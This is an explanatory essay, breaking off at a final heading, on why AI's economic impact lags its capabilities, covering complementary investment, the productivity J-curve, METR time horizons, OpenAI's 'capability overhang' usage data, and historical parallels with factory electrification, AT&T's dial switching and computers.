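# How delays in complementary investment can hide what AI systems are able to do

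## Capability, complements and realised impact

Complementary investment is spending on the new processes, skills, data and software that a technology needs before it delivers its full benefit. A hospital that buys an electronic records system must also copy in its old files, retrain its nurses and rearrange its ward rounds, and the system may slow everybody down until this is done. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need the same kind of spending, so their effect on the economy can lag years behind their capabilities. Anyone who judges them by that effect in the meantime will underestimate what they can do.

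By late 2026, AI's capabilities and its realised impact look far apart. AI models finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous theorems. Yet in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), nine in ten of nearly 6,000 executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. Timing explains some of the gap, since models have improved since the survey. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. But executives who spoke to Peck for *AI's anti-change agents* (2026) in November 2026 described much the same situation, in which businesses spend billions of dollars on giving workers access to AI tools and most have not worked out what to do next.

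### Terms from economics

A *general-purpose technology* is one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The usual examples are steam, electricity and computing, and AI appears to fit. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied business customers of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and found that employees used AI for writing, technical work, legal questions, tax and many other tasks. Drawing on earlier research on general-purpose technologies, they also warn that a firm can buy one without putting it to good use.

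Much of the capital that complementary investment creates is *intangible capital*, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as software, know-how and ways of organising work. A bakery's accounts include its oven but not the routine that gets bread to forty shops before seven in the morning, although the bakery may have spent years working it out. Official statistics also miss many such assets, so researchers use proxies. Chatterji and colleagues added up past spending on selling and administration per employee, and found that US public companies with a higher total in 2021 were more likely to adopt ChatGPT's business version in 2024 and 2025. The link was half as strong, and no longer statistically significant, when they excluded technology and research-heavy sectors.

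The missing assets distort *total factor productivity* (TFP) growth, a common measure of technical progress. TFP growth is the output growth left over after accounting for growth in measured capital and labour. If output grows by 3 per cent, and extra machines, buildings and working hours account for 2 percentage points of that, TFP has grown by 1 per cent. A firm that assigns its best people to rebuild its processes uses working hours but produces little that statisticians count. Its productivity looks lower than it is, or actually falls, and then rises once the new processes increase output. Economists call this dip and recovery the *productivity J-curve*, after its shape on a chart.

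### Test scores, latent capability and realised impact

When people discuss what AI "can do", they often fail to distinguish between a model's test score, what it could do with better tools and skilled use, and what it has changed in the world.

One of the best-known test scores is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection, have the model attempt the tasks, and fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR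 had few tasks that long. By November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) was relaying a report of roughly a human working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. METR's own update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Such a score holds for work that resembles the test, but a model with a high score can do less well at real work. METR (2026) cautioned in January that time horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to read and operate a computer screen. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains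 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, although two of them lead its index of test results.

A test score can also be too low, for example when a tester judges a model by its answer to a single question typed into a chat window, without tools. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Part of this work is building *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work in many steps. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's test score and what it could do with better elicitation. Evaluators can narrow this gap in a laboratory without any firm changing how it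 works.

*Latent capability* is what a model could do with available tools and skilled use but nobody has yet seen it do. *Realised impact* is the change in output, employment, research or harm that AI has caused. The *adoption gap* is the difference between everything a model could do with those tools and that skill and its realised impact. People can close this gap only by reorganising work. A better test score does not narrow it and may widen it.

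The same distinctions apply to safety, because harm is a kind of impact. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do or enable serious harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. Some evaluators measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources alone. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a model and the internet, and 20 of another 100 complete it with the internet only. The uplift is 10 percentage points, regardless of how impressive the model's answers looked.

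### A 100-minute office process

A large gain in AI capability can produce a much smaller gain for a firm if the rest of the firm's process stays the same. In an invented example, an insurer spends 100 minutes of staff time on each claim decision letter: a clerk drafts it in 40 minutes, a senior colleague reviews it in 40, and a manager approves it in 20. The insurer then buys an AI system that makes drafting ten times as fast, cutting it to 4 minutes. Review and approval take as long as before, so each letter now takes 64 minutes, and the whole process is about 1.6 times as fast.

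The rule behind this is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.4, so even instant drafting would leave 60 minutes of review and approval, making the whole process only 1.67 times faster. To get past that limit, the insurer has to change the other steps. It might write down its standards for a sound letter, have software check each draft against the claim file, and ask the reviewer to read only the passages the software flags. If review falls to 10 minutes, the letter takes 34 minutes. If the manager also gives standing approval to small claims, and average approval time falls to 5 minutes, the letter takes 19 minutes.

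| Change | Drafting | Review | Approval | Total (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Drafting 10 times faster | 4 | 40 | 20 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Drafting 100 times faster | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 60.4 | 1.7 |
| Drafting 10 times faster, review redesigned | 4 | 10 | 20 | 34 | 2.9 |
| Drafting 10 times faster, review and approval redesigned | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 | 5.3 |

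Suppose a new model drafts ten times faster than the last one. A test of drafting speed would show the full tenfold gain. An observer who measured only the time taken to finish a letter would see it fall by less than 6 per cent, from 64 minutes to 60.4, and might conclude that AI progress had stalled. The insurer's adoption gap is the difference between the 64 minutes it takes now and the 19 it could reach with the tools it already has.

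If the checks and training for the redesign take 300 hours of staff time, and the new review saves 30 minutes a letter, the insurer needs 600 letters to break even. Until then, it will have spent more hours per letter than it would have without the redesign, which is a small example of the J-curve. Its accounts may show no asset for those hours. The gain in the table is also uncertain, because fluent drafts with hidden errors could lengthen review. If review took 76 minutes, the gain would disappear. Any time saved raises output only if staff put it to use.

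### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

In January 2026 OpenAI adopted the phrase "capability overhang" for a gap of this kind and used it in three senses within four days. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), dated 18 January, defined the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them, which comes close to the adoption gap. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), released on 21 January, defined it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users are using them, which leaves out value. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, launched that document the same day. His *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) placed the gap "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else".

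OpenAI's measurements fit Osborne's version best, because they compare users with other users. The company measured how much reasoning its models did for each subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, a plan that costs 20 US dollars a month. A power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much as the median user. The ratio per message was almost three, so a good part of the difference comes from sending more messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as much per person as the lagging ones; a companion paper on Europe from OpenAI (2026) specifies that the country measure is based on the median active Plus subscriber. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI concedes that selection may play a part, since people who pay for Plus in a poorer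 country are probably keener users than their neighbours.

All these figures are based on reasoning tokens, the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a model generates while working towards an answer. Their number is a reasonable measure of how much computation a model uses on someone's requests. It does not show whether the answer was right, whether the problem needed that much work, or whether anyone acted on the result.

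The token count is a weak sign even of good reasoning. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of reasoning with its accuracy for eight variants of openly available models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. The average correlation was −0.59, meaning that longer reasoning went with more wrong answers. Harder problems probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the correlation does not prove that extra reasoning causes errors, but it is evidence against treating more tokens as a sign of better work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of the research, adds that models tend to reason at great length about simple problems and too little about complex ones.

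There is also little evidence linking token use to business results. After allowing for other differences between firms, Chatterji and colleagues found no meaningful association between revenue per employee and output tokens per employee. But as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, the revenue figures date from before the firms adopted ChatGPT, so the result cannot show whether AI use raised revenue. OpenAI later reported in *Enterprise signals* that the top tenth of its business customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per user as typical firms in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. It ranks the firms by this same measure each month, and agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chat does. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value because a short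 response can be very valuable.

The company also calls the January comparison an "imperfect proxy" and argues that it understates the overhang, because it leaves out the heaviest users and does not measure the models' upper limit. The comparison could also overstate the overhang. A subscriber who wants help with two emails a week may already get everything useful the model can offer them. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes the same point about the 19 per cent of active business users who, by the company's count, have never tried data analysis, because some of them may have no data to analyse. The article also notes that OpenAI cannot see how much a country uses rival models, and that the company's figures do not establish a causal link with productivity.

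OpenAI gains when people use its models more. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote that "adoption drives revenue", described pricing that rises with usage, and named closing the gap between what models can do and how people use them as the company's priority for 2026. *Ending the Capability Overhang* ends by offering governments partnerships. The sevenfold figure is still good evidence that people with the same subscription use the same models to very different depths, but it does not show how much value the typical subscriber is missing.

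### Four views of the delay

People who accept that an adoption gap exists disagree about how long it will last and whether to welcome it. Some expect a long delay, as with electricity and computers, because firms reorganise slowly whatever the technology. Others expect a short one, because AI is software that runs on machines people already own and can do part of the work of integrating itself. Those who worry about disruption see a benefit in slow adoption, because it gives governments, workers and safety researchers time to adapt before the effects grow large. Others worry that slow adoption hides danger, because a model that has had little economic effect may already be able to do serious harm.

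## The case for a long delay: electricity, telephone exchanges and computers

People who expect AI's economic effects to take decades usually start with electricity. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the Stanford economic historian Paul David compared computers with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, to try to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's summary of David's argument. Only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting by then, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to David's figures as reported in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David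 argued that motors made factories more productive only once manufacturers had rebuilt the factories around them.

### From line shafts to separate motors

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

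The first manufacturers to electrify put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the looms and the work stayed as they were. Fuel savings could not amount to much either, because fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. A factory that burned a quarter less coal would have cut total costs by less than 1 per cent.

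In the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short line shaft for one group of machines. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting in total. Managers could shut down one department while the others ran, and architects could put workshops in separate wings, but belts still connected every machine to a shaft. "Unit drive", with a motor on each machine, removed the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order they were used to make the product. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been, and roofs that no longer carried shafting could be lighter and have skylights. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Many of these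 manufacturers were enthusiasts, so the figures may overstate the gains.

Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of factory drive in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. Unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War, at about the time productivity growth increased. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries where electrification had gone further.

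Besides electricity, changes in the labour market probably contributed to the productivity surge across industries. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept their workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and these labour market changes, so the rearrangement of factories explains only part of it.

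David and Wright's comparison with Britain supports the same conclusion. By the end of the 1930s British manufacturing was about as electrified as American, but its TFP growth had risen only from 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 to 1.9 per cent in 1924–37. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling and labour relations, which are also complements. They also found that Britain electrified faster than the United States once it had cheap power from a national grid, because a follower can copy what the pioneer had to work out. The delay measured in a pioneering country may therefore be longer than the delay in other countries or firms.

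### AT&T's switchboards

AT&T dominated the US telephone business for most of the twentieth century. By the 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and switchboard operators made up over half its workforce. Almon Strowger had invented a mechanical switch that could connect calls without operators in 1889, but AT&T didn't open its first dial exchange until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and it converted its last manual exchange in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why automation took so long at a company that had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment.

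Nearly everything else in the telephone business depended on the seemingly narrow task of plugging wires into a switchboard. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know the number. Dial service needed new telephone sets, new directories and sometimes new buildings. It replaced wages with capital costs, which upset the company's accounts and the prices that regulators had approved. Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented doing the company's work. In large cities, callers had been asking for an exchange by name and then giving four digits, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only numerals. AT&T printed letters beside the numerals so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name.

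Feigenbaum and Gross express the difficulty in a small model. A firm carries out several activities, each consisting of a task of its own and one task that all the activities share, which at AT&T was switching. The firm can do either task by hand or by machine. An activity costs 1 unit, minus α/2 for each of its two tasks that the firm automates, and minus β if both tasks use the same method, since matched methods work better together. The cost of each activity is therefore:

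- 1 − β if the firm does everything by hand;
- 1 − α/2 if it automates only the shared task;
- 1 − α − β if it automates everything.

Suppose that α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. Doing everything by hand costs 0.85. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.90, so the firm would refuse the machine even if it were free, and a manager who tried it without automating the other tasks would correctly report that it made things worse. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but the firm must then pay to convert every task.

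Census records from 1910 to 1940 fit this account. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that in cities of up to 100,000 people, the change to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30 per cent. Meanwhile, the number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers grew. The records show that work changed along with the machines, but not how many years the reorganisation took.

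City size explains much of the later pattern of mechanisation. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so there are more than a billion among 45,000 subscribers and about 125,000 among 500. Manual switching became very hard to manage in big cities but remained adequate in small towns. By 1940 AT&T and other companies had at least partly mechanised 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent of the rest. The island exchange that stayed manual until 1978 served a population of about 2,000.

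Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation rewarded AT&T for spending on equipment, because it could use that spending to justify higher rates. They also doubt that being a regulated monopoly explains AT&T's slowness, since state-run telephone services took just as long to automate. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But none of these services faced much competition, so the comparison cannot show how fast a competitive industry would have moved.

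### Computers and co-invention

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox, and David set out to explain it in 1990.

Part of the explanation is that computers were not yet widespread. David and Wright cite estimates of computers' share of the services that US businesses got from their durable equipment. The share was 0.56 per cent in 1979 (1.5 per cent with other office machines included), 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent by 1990. They reckon that the economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as American factories had been electrified at the start of the century. So few machines could hardly have raised national productivity much, however well firms used them.

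Firms also needed time to find ways of using the machines. In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein called the inventing that a technology's users have to do themselves "co-invention". A computer maker can sell every bank the same machine, but each bank must work out how to run loans on it, who may change a record and what happens to the clerks who used to keep the files. Bresnahan and Greenstein studied large organisations that were replacing mainframes with networks of smaller computers. Those with the most complicated uses tended to be slow to switch, even where they stood to gain a great deal, because they had the most to reinvent.

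In 2002, Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared large US firms by their spending on computers, the skills of their staff and the way they organised work, including how far they relied on teams and let employees make decisions. Firms that ranked high on one of these measures tended to rank high on the others, and computers were associated with higher output, especially in firms that had also reorganised. Feigenbaum and Gross cite the study as evidence that using information technology productively requires intangible as well as physical investment. The comparison does not establish cause and effect, because a well-run firm may buy computers, hire graduates and delegate decisions, yet do well for some other reason.

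US output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the two decades before 1995, then by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, before slowing again. Supporters of David's argument could say that he was right to ask for patience, and the productivity J-curve is a formal version of the same idea. But firms were also getting better technology in those years, as chips improved unusually fast and the internet spread. Some of the gain came from the factories that made computers and did not require customers to reorganise.

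Writing in 1999, while the revival was under way, David and Wright thought it reasonable to argue from the history of electricity that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. They did not think this history could show that a surge had to come, or when it would.

### Adoption lags across countries

Electricity, switchboards and computers are three cases, and a larger sample might show whether they are typical. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay varied widely. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put the mean at 47 years and the standard deviation at 39.

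Few countries have records of when anyone first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of the growth in its use. Early on, each new version of a technology adds a lot to what came before, and use grows fast. Later versions add less, and growth settles down. If the growth of telephone use is slowing sharply in one country and is already steady in another, the first country probably adopted telephones more recently. The equation they estimate for each country and technology is:

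*m* = β₁ + *y* + β₂*t* + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(*t* − *T*) − (1 − α)(*y* − *l*)] + ε

Here *m* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, *y* is the logarithm of national output, *y* − *l* is the logarithm of output per person, *t* is the year and ε is an error term. Comin and Hobijn set μ at 1.3 and α, capital's share of income, at 0.3. The main unknown is *T*, the year of adoption, and the lag is *T* minus the year of invention. The term ln(*t* − *T*) makes the curve bend, because it rises ten times as fast five years after adoption as fifty years after. The level of use does not affect *T*, because β₁ can differ between countries. For steam and motor ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

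The method often fails. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of country and technology, but they discarded 394 because the method produced a date more than ten years before the technology's invention, and about 51 more because the results were too imprecise. The causes of failure included noisy records, wars and decolonisation, so the remaining pairs probably lean towards countries with steadier histories.

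Lags have shortened. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026) and found a mean lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their averages.

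| Technology | Year of invention | Mean adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Some of the fall in adoption lags comes from how researchers measure them. The data on 4G end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that adopt late are missing. The 4G figures also count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Still, personal computers and the internet have existed long enough to show long lags, and their lags are far shorter than those of the telephone or electricity.

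These averages measure how long a technology took to reach a country, not how long firms needed to reorganise around it, and they include many poor countries that waited for roads, power lines or foreign currency. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates this lag separately from how much people use a technology after it arrives. Fink and colleagues put the average intensity of use in developing economies at 53 per cent of that in advanced ones. A long lag in Comin and Hobijn's sense is therefore little help in predicting how long an American insurer will take to redesign its claims department. A short lag doesn't mean firms will reorganise quickly either, since AI chatbots can reach a country within days and change very little there.

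### Hindsight and immature technology

Economists who write about electricity, telephones and computers chose these cases in hindsight, because the delay was striking. Many other important technologies spread quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which American farmers adopted fast wherever it suited local conditions, and vaccines and antibiotics, which improved public health without much change in how doctors worked. They suggest that the difference lies in how many other tasks the new technology affects. A bank can add an AI fraud detector to its existing payment system, whereas a drug company that finds candidate molecules faster still has to test them. History therefore supports expecting long delays where one change forces many others, but not for new technologies in general.

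A harder problem for the historical case is that it leaves out failures, such as inventions that showed no economic effect for thirty years and then disappeared. During those thirty years, a failure looks much the same as a slow success, so an absence of results is not by itself evidence that a technology will eventually succeed. The cross-country studies do not remove this bias, because they also cover major technologies that spread widely.

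The comparison with AI also depends on how much of each delay came from the technology itself. If factories were slow to adopt motors because those available in 1890 were too weak or too expensive, the delay is no precedent for an AI system whose abilities go unused. The record supports David less than the usual retelling suggests. According to Devine, direct-current motors usually had less than one horsepower before 1885. Alternating-current motors, on sale from the early 1890s, were cheaper and simpler but could not change speed without a serious loss of performance. In 1901 most machine tools had no provision for attaching a motor directly, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines. The price of electricity was another obstacle. According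 to David and Wright, the real price charged by utilities fell substantially only after 1914–17.

Another important cause of delay in their account was that many manufacturers owned serviceable factories designed for steam, and replacing them early would have lost money. These firms were waiting for their buildings and equipment to wear out. This delay was separate from any problem with the motors and from the difficulty of working out a new way to run a factory.

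The ninety-year figure for AT&T also overstates the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross quote an internal company history which found that automatic equipment tested in the early 1900s brought no material savings and no better service than operators did. Mechanical switches took about another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy, and in 1917 AT&T recommended them for large cities. By 1940 dial service had reached 60 per cent of the company's system, and most of the remaining delay came from small exchanges where the machines saved little. Still, the early switches were good enough for a few independent companies, which had installed them in rural areas where round-the-clock service by operators was hard to provide.

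Solar power and electric cars show the same problem in the cross-country averages. Fink and colleagues count from 1954 for solar power, based on a silicon cell at Bell Labs, and from 1973 for electric cars, based on a General Motors prototype. Electric cars were still unfinished in 1980, so drivers who did not buy one then were not slow to adopt a finished technology.

The delays are better measured from the time when some users were already getting the full benefit. For factories this was around 1901, when manufacturers were reporting gains of 20 to 30 per cent, and most of industry followed in the 1920s. For telephones it was about 1917, and the large cities had mostly converted by 1940. Measured this way, each delay lasted roughly two decades. Reorganisation alone probably accounts for less than that, because during those decades power also became cheaper, toolmakers redesigned their machines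 and cities grew. The delay for computers is harder to calculate, because the machines improved so quickly that the firms of 1995 were adopting a different technology from the one Solow had written about.

The same check works for AI. If some firms gain a lot from the same models and tools that have done little for their competitors, the competitors have an adoption gap. If capable firms reorganise around the models and still gain nothing, the more likely explanation is that the models cannot yet do the work.

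## How unmeasured investment distorts productivity statistics

Part of the delay between a new technology and its measured benefits may exist only in official statistics, which miss much of the intangible capital that firms build. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) expresses this idea as a formula and uses it to correct US productivity figures for the computer era. The corrections are large, but they rely on share prices to value unrecorded assets, and share prices also reflect other things.

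### Growth accounting with intangible capital

Ordinary growth accounting starts from the equation *Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*). *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *F* describes how much those inputs can produce together. *A* is total factor productivity. If markets are competitive, each input earns what it adds to output, so economists can use its share of income to work out its contribution to growth. With *g*( ) standing for a growth rate, productivity growth is:

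*g*(*A*) = *g*(*Y*) − *a* × *g*(*K*) − *b* × *g*(*L*)

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of output paid to capital and labour. Because productivity growth is a remainder, any mistake in measuring output or inputs ends up in it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the intangible capital that official figures leave out:

*Y* + φ*I* = *B* × *F*(*K*, *U*, *L*)

*Y* is still measured output. *I* is the new intangible capital that firms build in a year and φ is its price, so φ*I* is the value of hidden investment. *U* is the stock of intangible capital that firms have already built, which helps to produce output alongside machines and labour. *B* is true productivity. The gap between measured and true productivity growth is then:

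*g*(*A*) − *g*(*B*) = η × (*g*(*A*) − *g*(*I*)) + (1 − η) × *u* × *g*(*U*)

- *g*(*A*) is measured productivity growth and *g*(*B*) is true productivity growth.
- η is hidden investment as a share of total output, φ*I* / (*Y* + φ*I*).
- *g*(*I*) is the growth rate of hidden investment.
- *g*(*U*) is the growth rate of the stock of intangible capital.
- *u* is the income that this stock earns, as a share of measured output.

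The formula combines two errors of opposite sign. The first comes from uncounted output. When hidden investment grows quickly, η × (*g*(*A*) − *g*(*I*)) is negative and measured productivity growth is too low. The second comes from uncounted input. Intangible capital helps make goods that statisticians count, but they don't count the capital itself, so they attribute the output it produces to higher productivity. While the stock of this capital is growing, (1 − η) × *u* × *g*(*U*) is positive and measured growth is too high.

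Firms have to build a new kind of capital before they can use it, so uncounted output usually has a larger effect than uncounted input at first, and a smaller one later. The error is therefore negative at first and positive later, which gives the J-curve its shape. The opposite order is mathematically possible.

### A worked example

In a simple example, an economy produces 100 units a year with a fixed number of machines and workers. In year 1 a new technology makes it 3 per cent more productive, and firms put the whole gain into redesigning their work. They do the same amount of redesign in years 2 and 3, then stop. Each unit of the intangible capital this creates adds 0.2 units of output a year from the following year, and none of it wears out.

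| Year | Measured output | Hidden investment | Total output | Intangible capital in use | Measured productivity growth | True productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 103 | 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 2 | 100.6 | 3 | 103.6 | 3 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 101.2 | 3 | 104.2 | 6 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 104.8 | 0 | 104.8 | 9 | 3.6% | 0% |

In year 1 measured output stays at 100, so measured productivity growth is zero, although the economy has become 3 per cent more productive. The formula gives the same error, because η × *g*(*I*) is the increase in hidden investment as a share of total output, which is 3 per cent. This holds even though hidden investment starts from zero, which makes its growth rate infinite.

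In years 2 and 3 the redesigned processes begin to raise measured output. Firms have more capital to work with, but the technology is no better than in year 1. Statisticians see the same machines, the same hours and more output, so they report a rise in productivity.

Measured productivity rises most in year 4, by 3.6 per cent, when the staff who had been redesigning processes go back to ordinary production. Their return accounts for about 3 points of that rise, and the extra intangible capital for the remaining 0.6. Someone reading the official figures would date the breakthrough three years late. They would also overestimate it, because by then measured productivity has risen by 4.8 per cent in total and true productivity by 3.

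A steady amount of hidden investment does not hold down measured growth, however large it is. In years 2 and 3 firms still put 3 units into redesign, yet measured growth is no longer too low. To take one percentage point off measured growth every year for ten years, hidden investment would have to rise by about 1 per cent of output each year, until it reached about a tenth of output. Anyone who blames the J-curve for a long run of poor productivity figures therefore has to show that hidden investment kept growing faster than the rest of the economy.

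### Inferring hidden assets from share prices

The formula requires a value for assets that do not appear in any accounts, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate it. Suppose a company owns computers worth 10 million dollars and has spent 90 million training staff and reorganising work around them. Its balance sheet includes only the computers, but investors who expect profits from both should value the two together at 100 million, or 10 dollars for each recorded dollar of computers. Economists call the ratio of a firm's market value to the replacement cost of its assets Tobin's *q*, and on this argument a ratio above 1 is a sign of hidden assets.

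Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated such ratios for research and development (R&D) from about 268,000 yearly records of US listed companies between 1962 and 2017. They related each company's market value to its total recorded assets and its accumulated R&D. Each dollar of recorded assets was associated with about $1 of market value, as the theory predicts, while each dollar of R&D was associated with about $2.70 in the simplest comparison. The R&D figure fell to about $1.50 after they also accounted for past selling and administrative spending and for lasting differences between companies. They conclude that each dollar of R&D comes with roughly $1 of hidden assets, and perhaps as much as $2.50.

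Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no comparable company data on computers, so they used an estimate that Brynjolfsson had published with Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang in 2002. In that study, each dollar of computer capital was associated with about 12 dollars of market value. The standard error was about 4 dollars, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 20 dollars. The later paper's main results assume a multiplier of 10 for both hardware and software, which implies 9 dollars of hidden assets for every recorded dollar. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried multipliers of 5, 3 and 2, which imply 4, 2 and 1 dollars of hidden assets.

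There was one more obstacle. Statisticians rarely observe what capital earns, so they subtract wages from output and treat the rest as capital's income. If firms own intangibles, some of that income belongs to the intangibles, and the usual calculation gives machines too much or too little weight. Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that intangible capital grows as fast as recorded capital, which leads to a simpler formula:

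*g*(*B*) = (1 − η) × *g*(*A*) + η × (*g*(*I*) − *g*(*K*))

Suppose measured productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, hidden investment is 5 per cent of total output, and recorded capital grows by 3 per cent. If hidden investment grows by 12 per cent, true productivity grows by 1.4 per cent. If hidden investment grows by only 3 per cent, true productivity grows by 0.95 per cent, slightly below the measured rate, even though hidden investment is the same share of output in both cases.

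This explains why the corrections for R&D and software differ so much. Companies have invested in R&D at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the two errors roughly cancel, and adjusted TFP at the end of 2017 was 1.6 per cent below the official level. Software investment grew much faster than other investment. Correcting for software alone, with the multiplier of 10, put TFP more than 12 per cent above the official level at the start of 2017. The correction for computer hardware was about 3 per cent.

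### The slowdown after 2004

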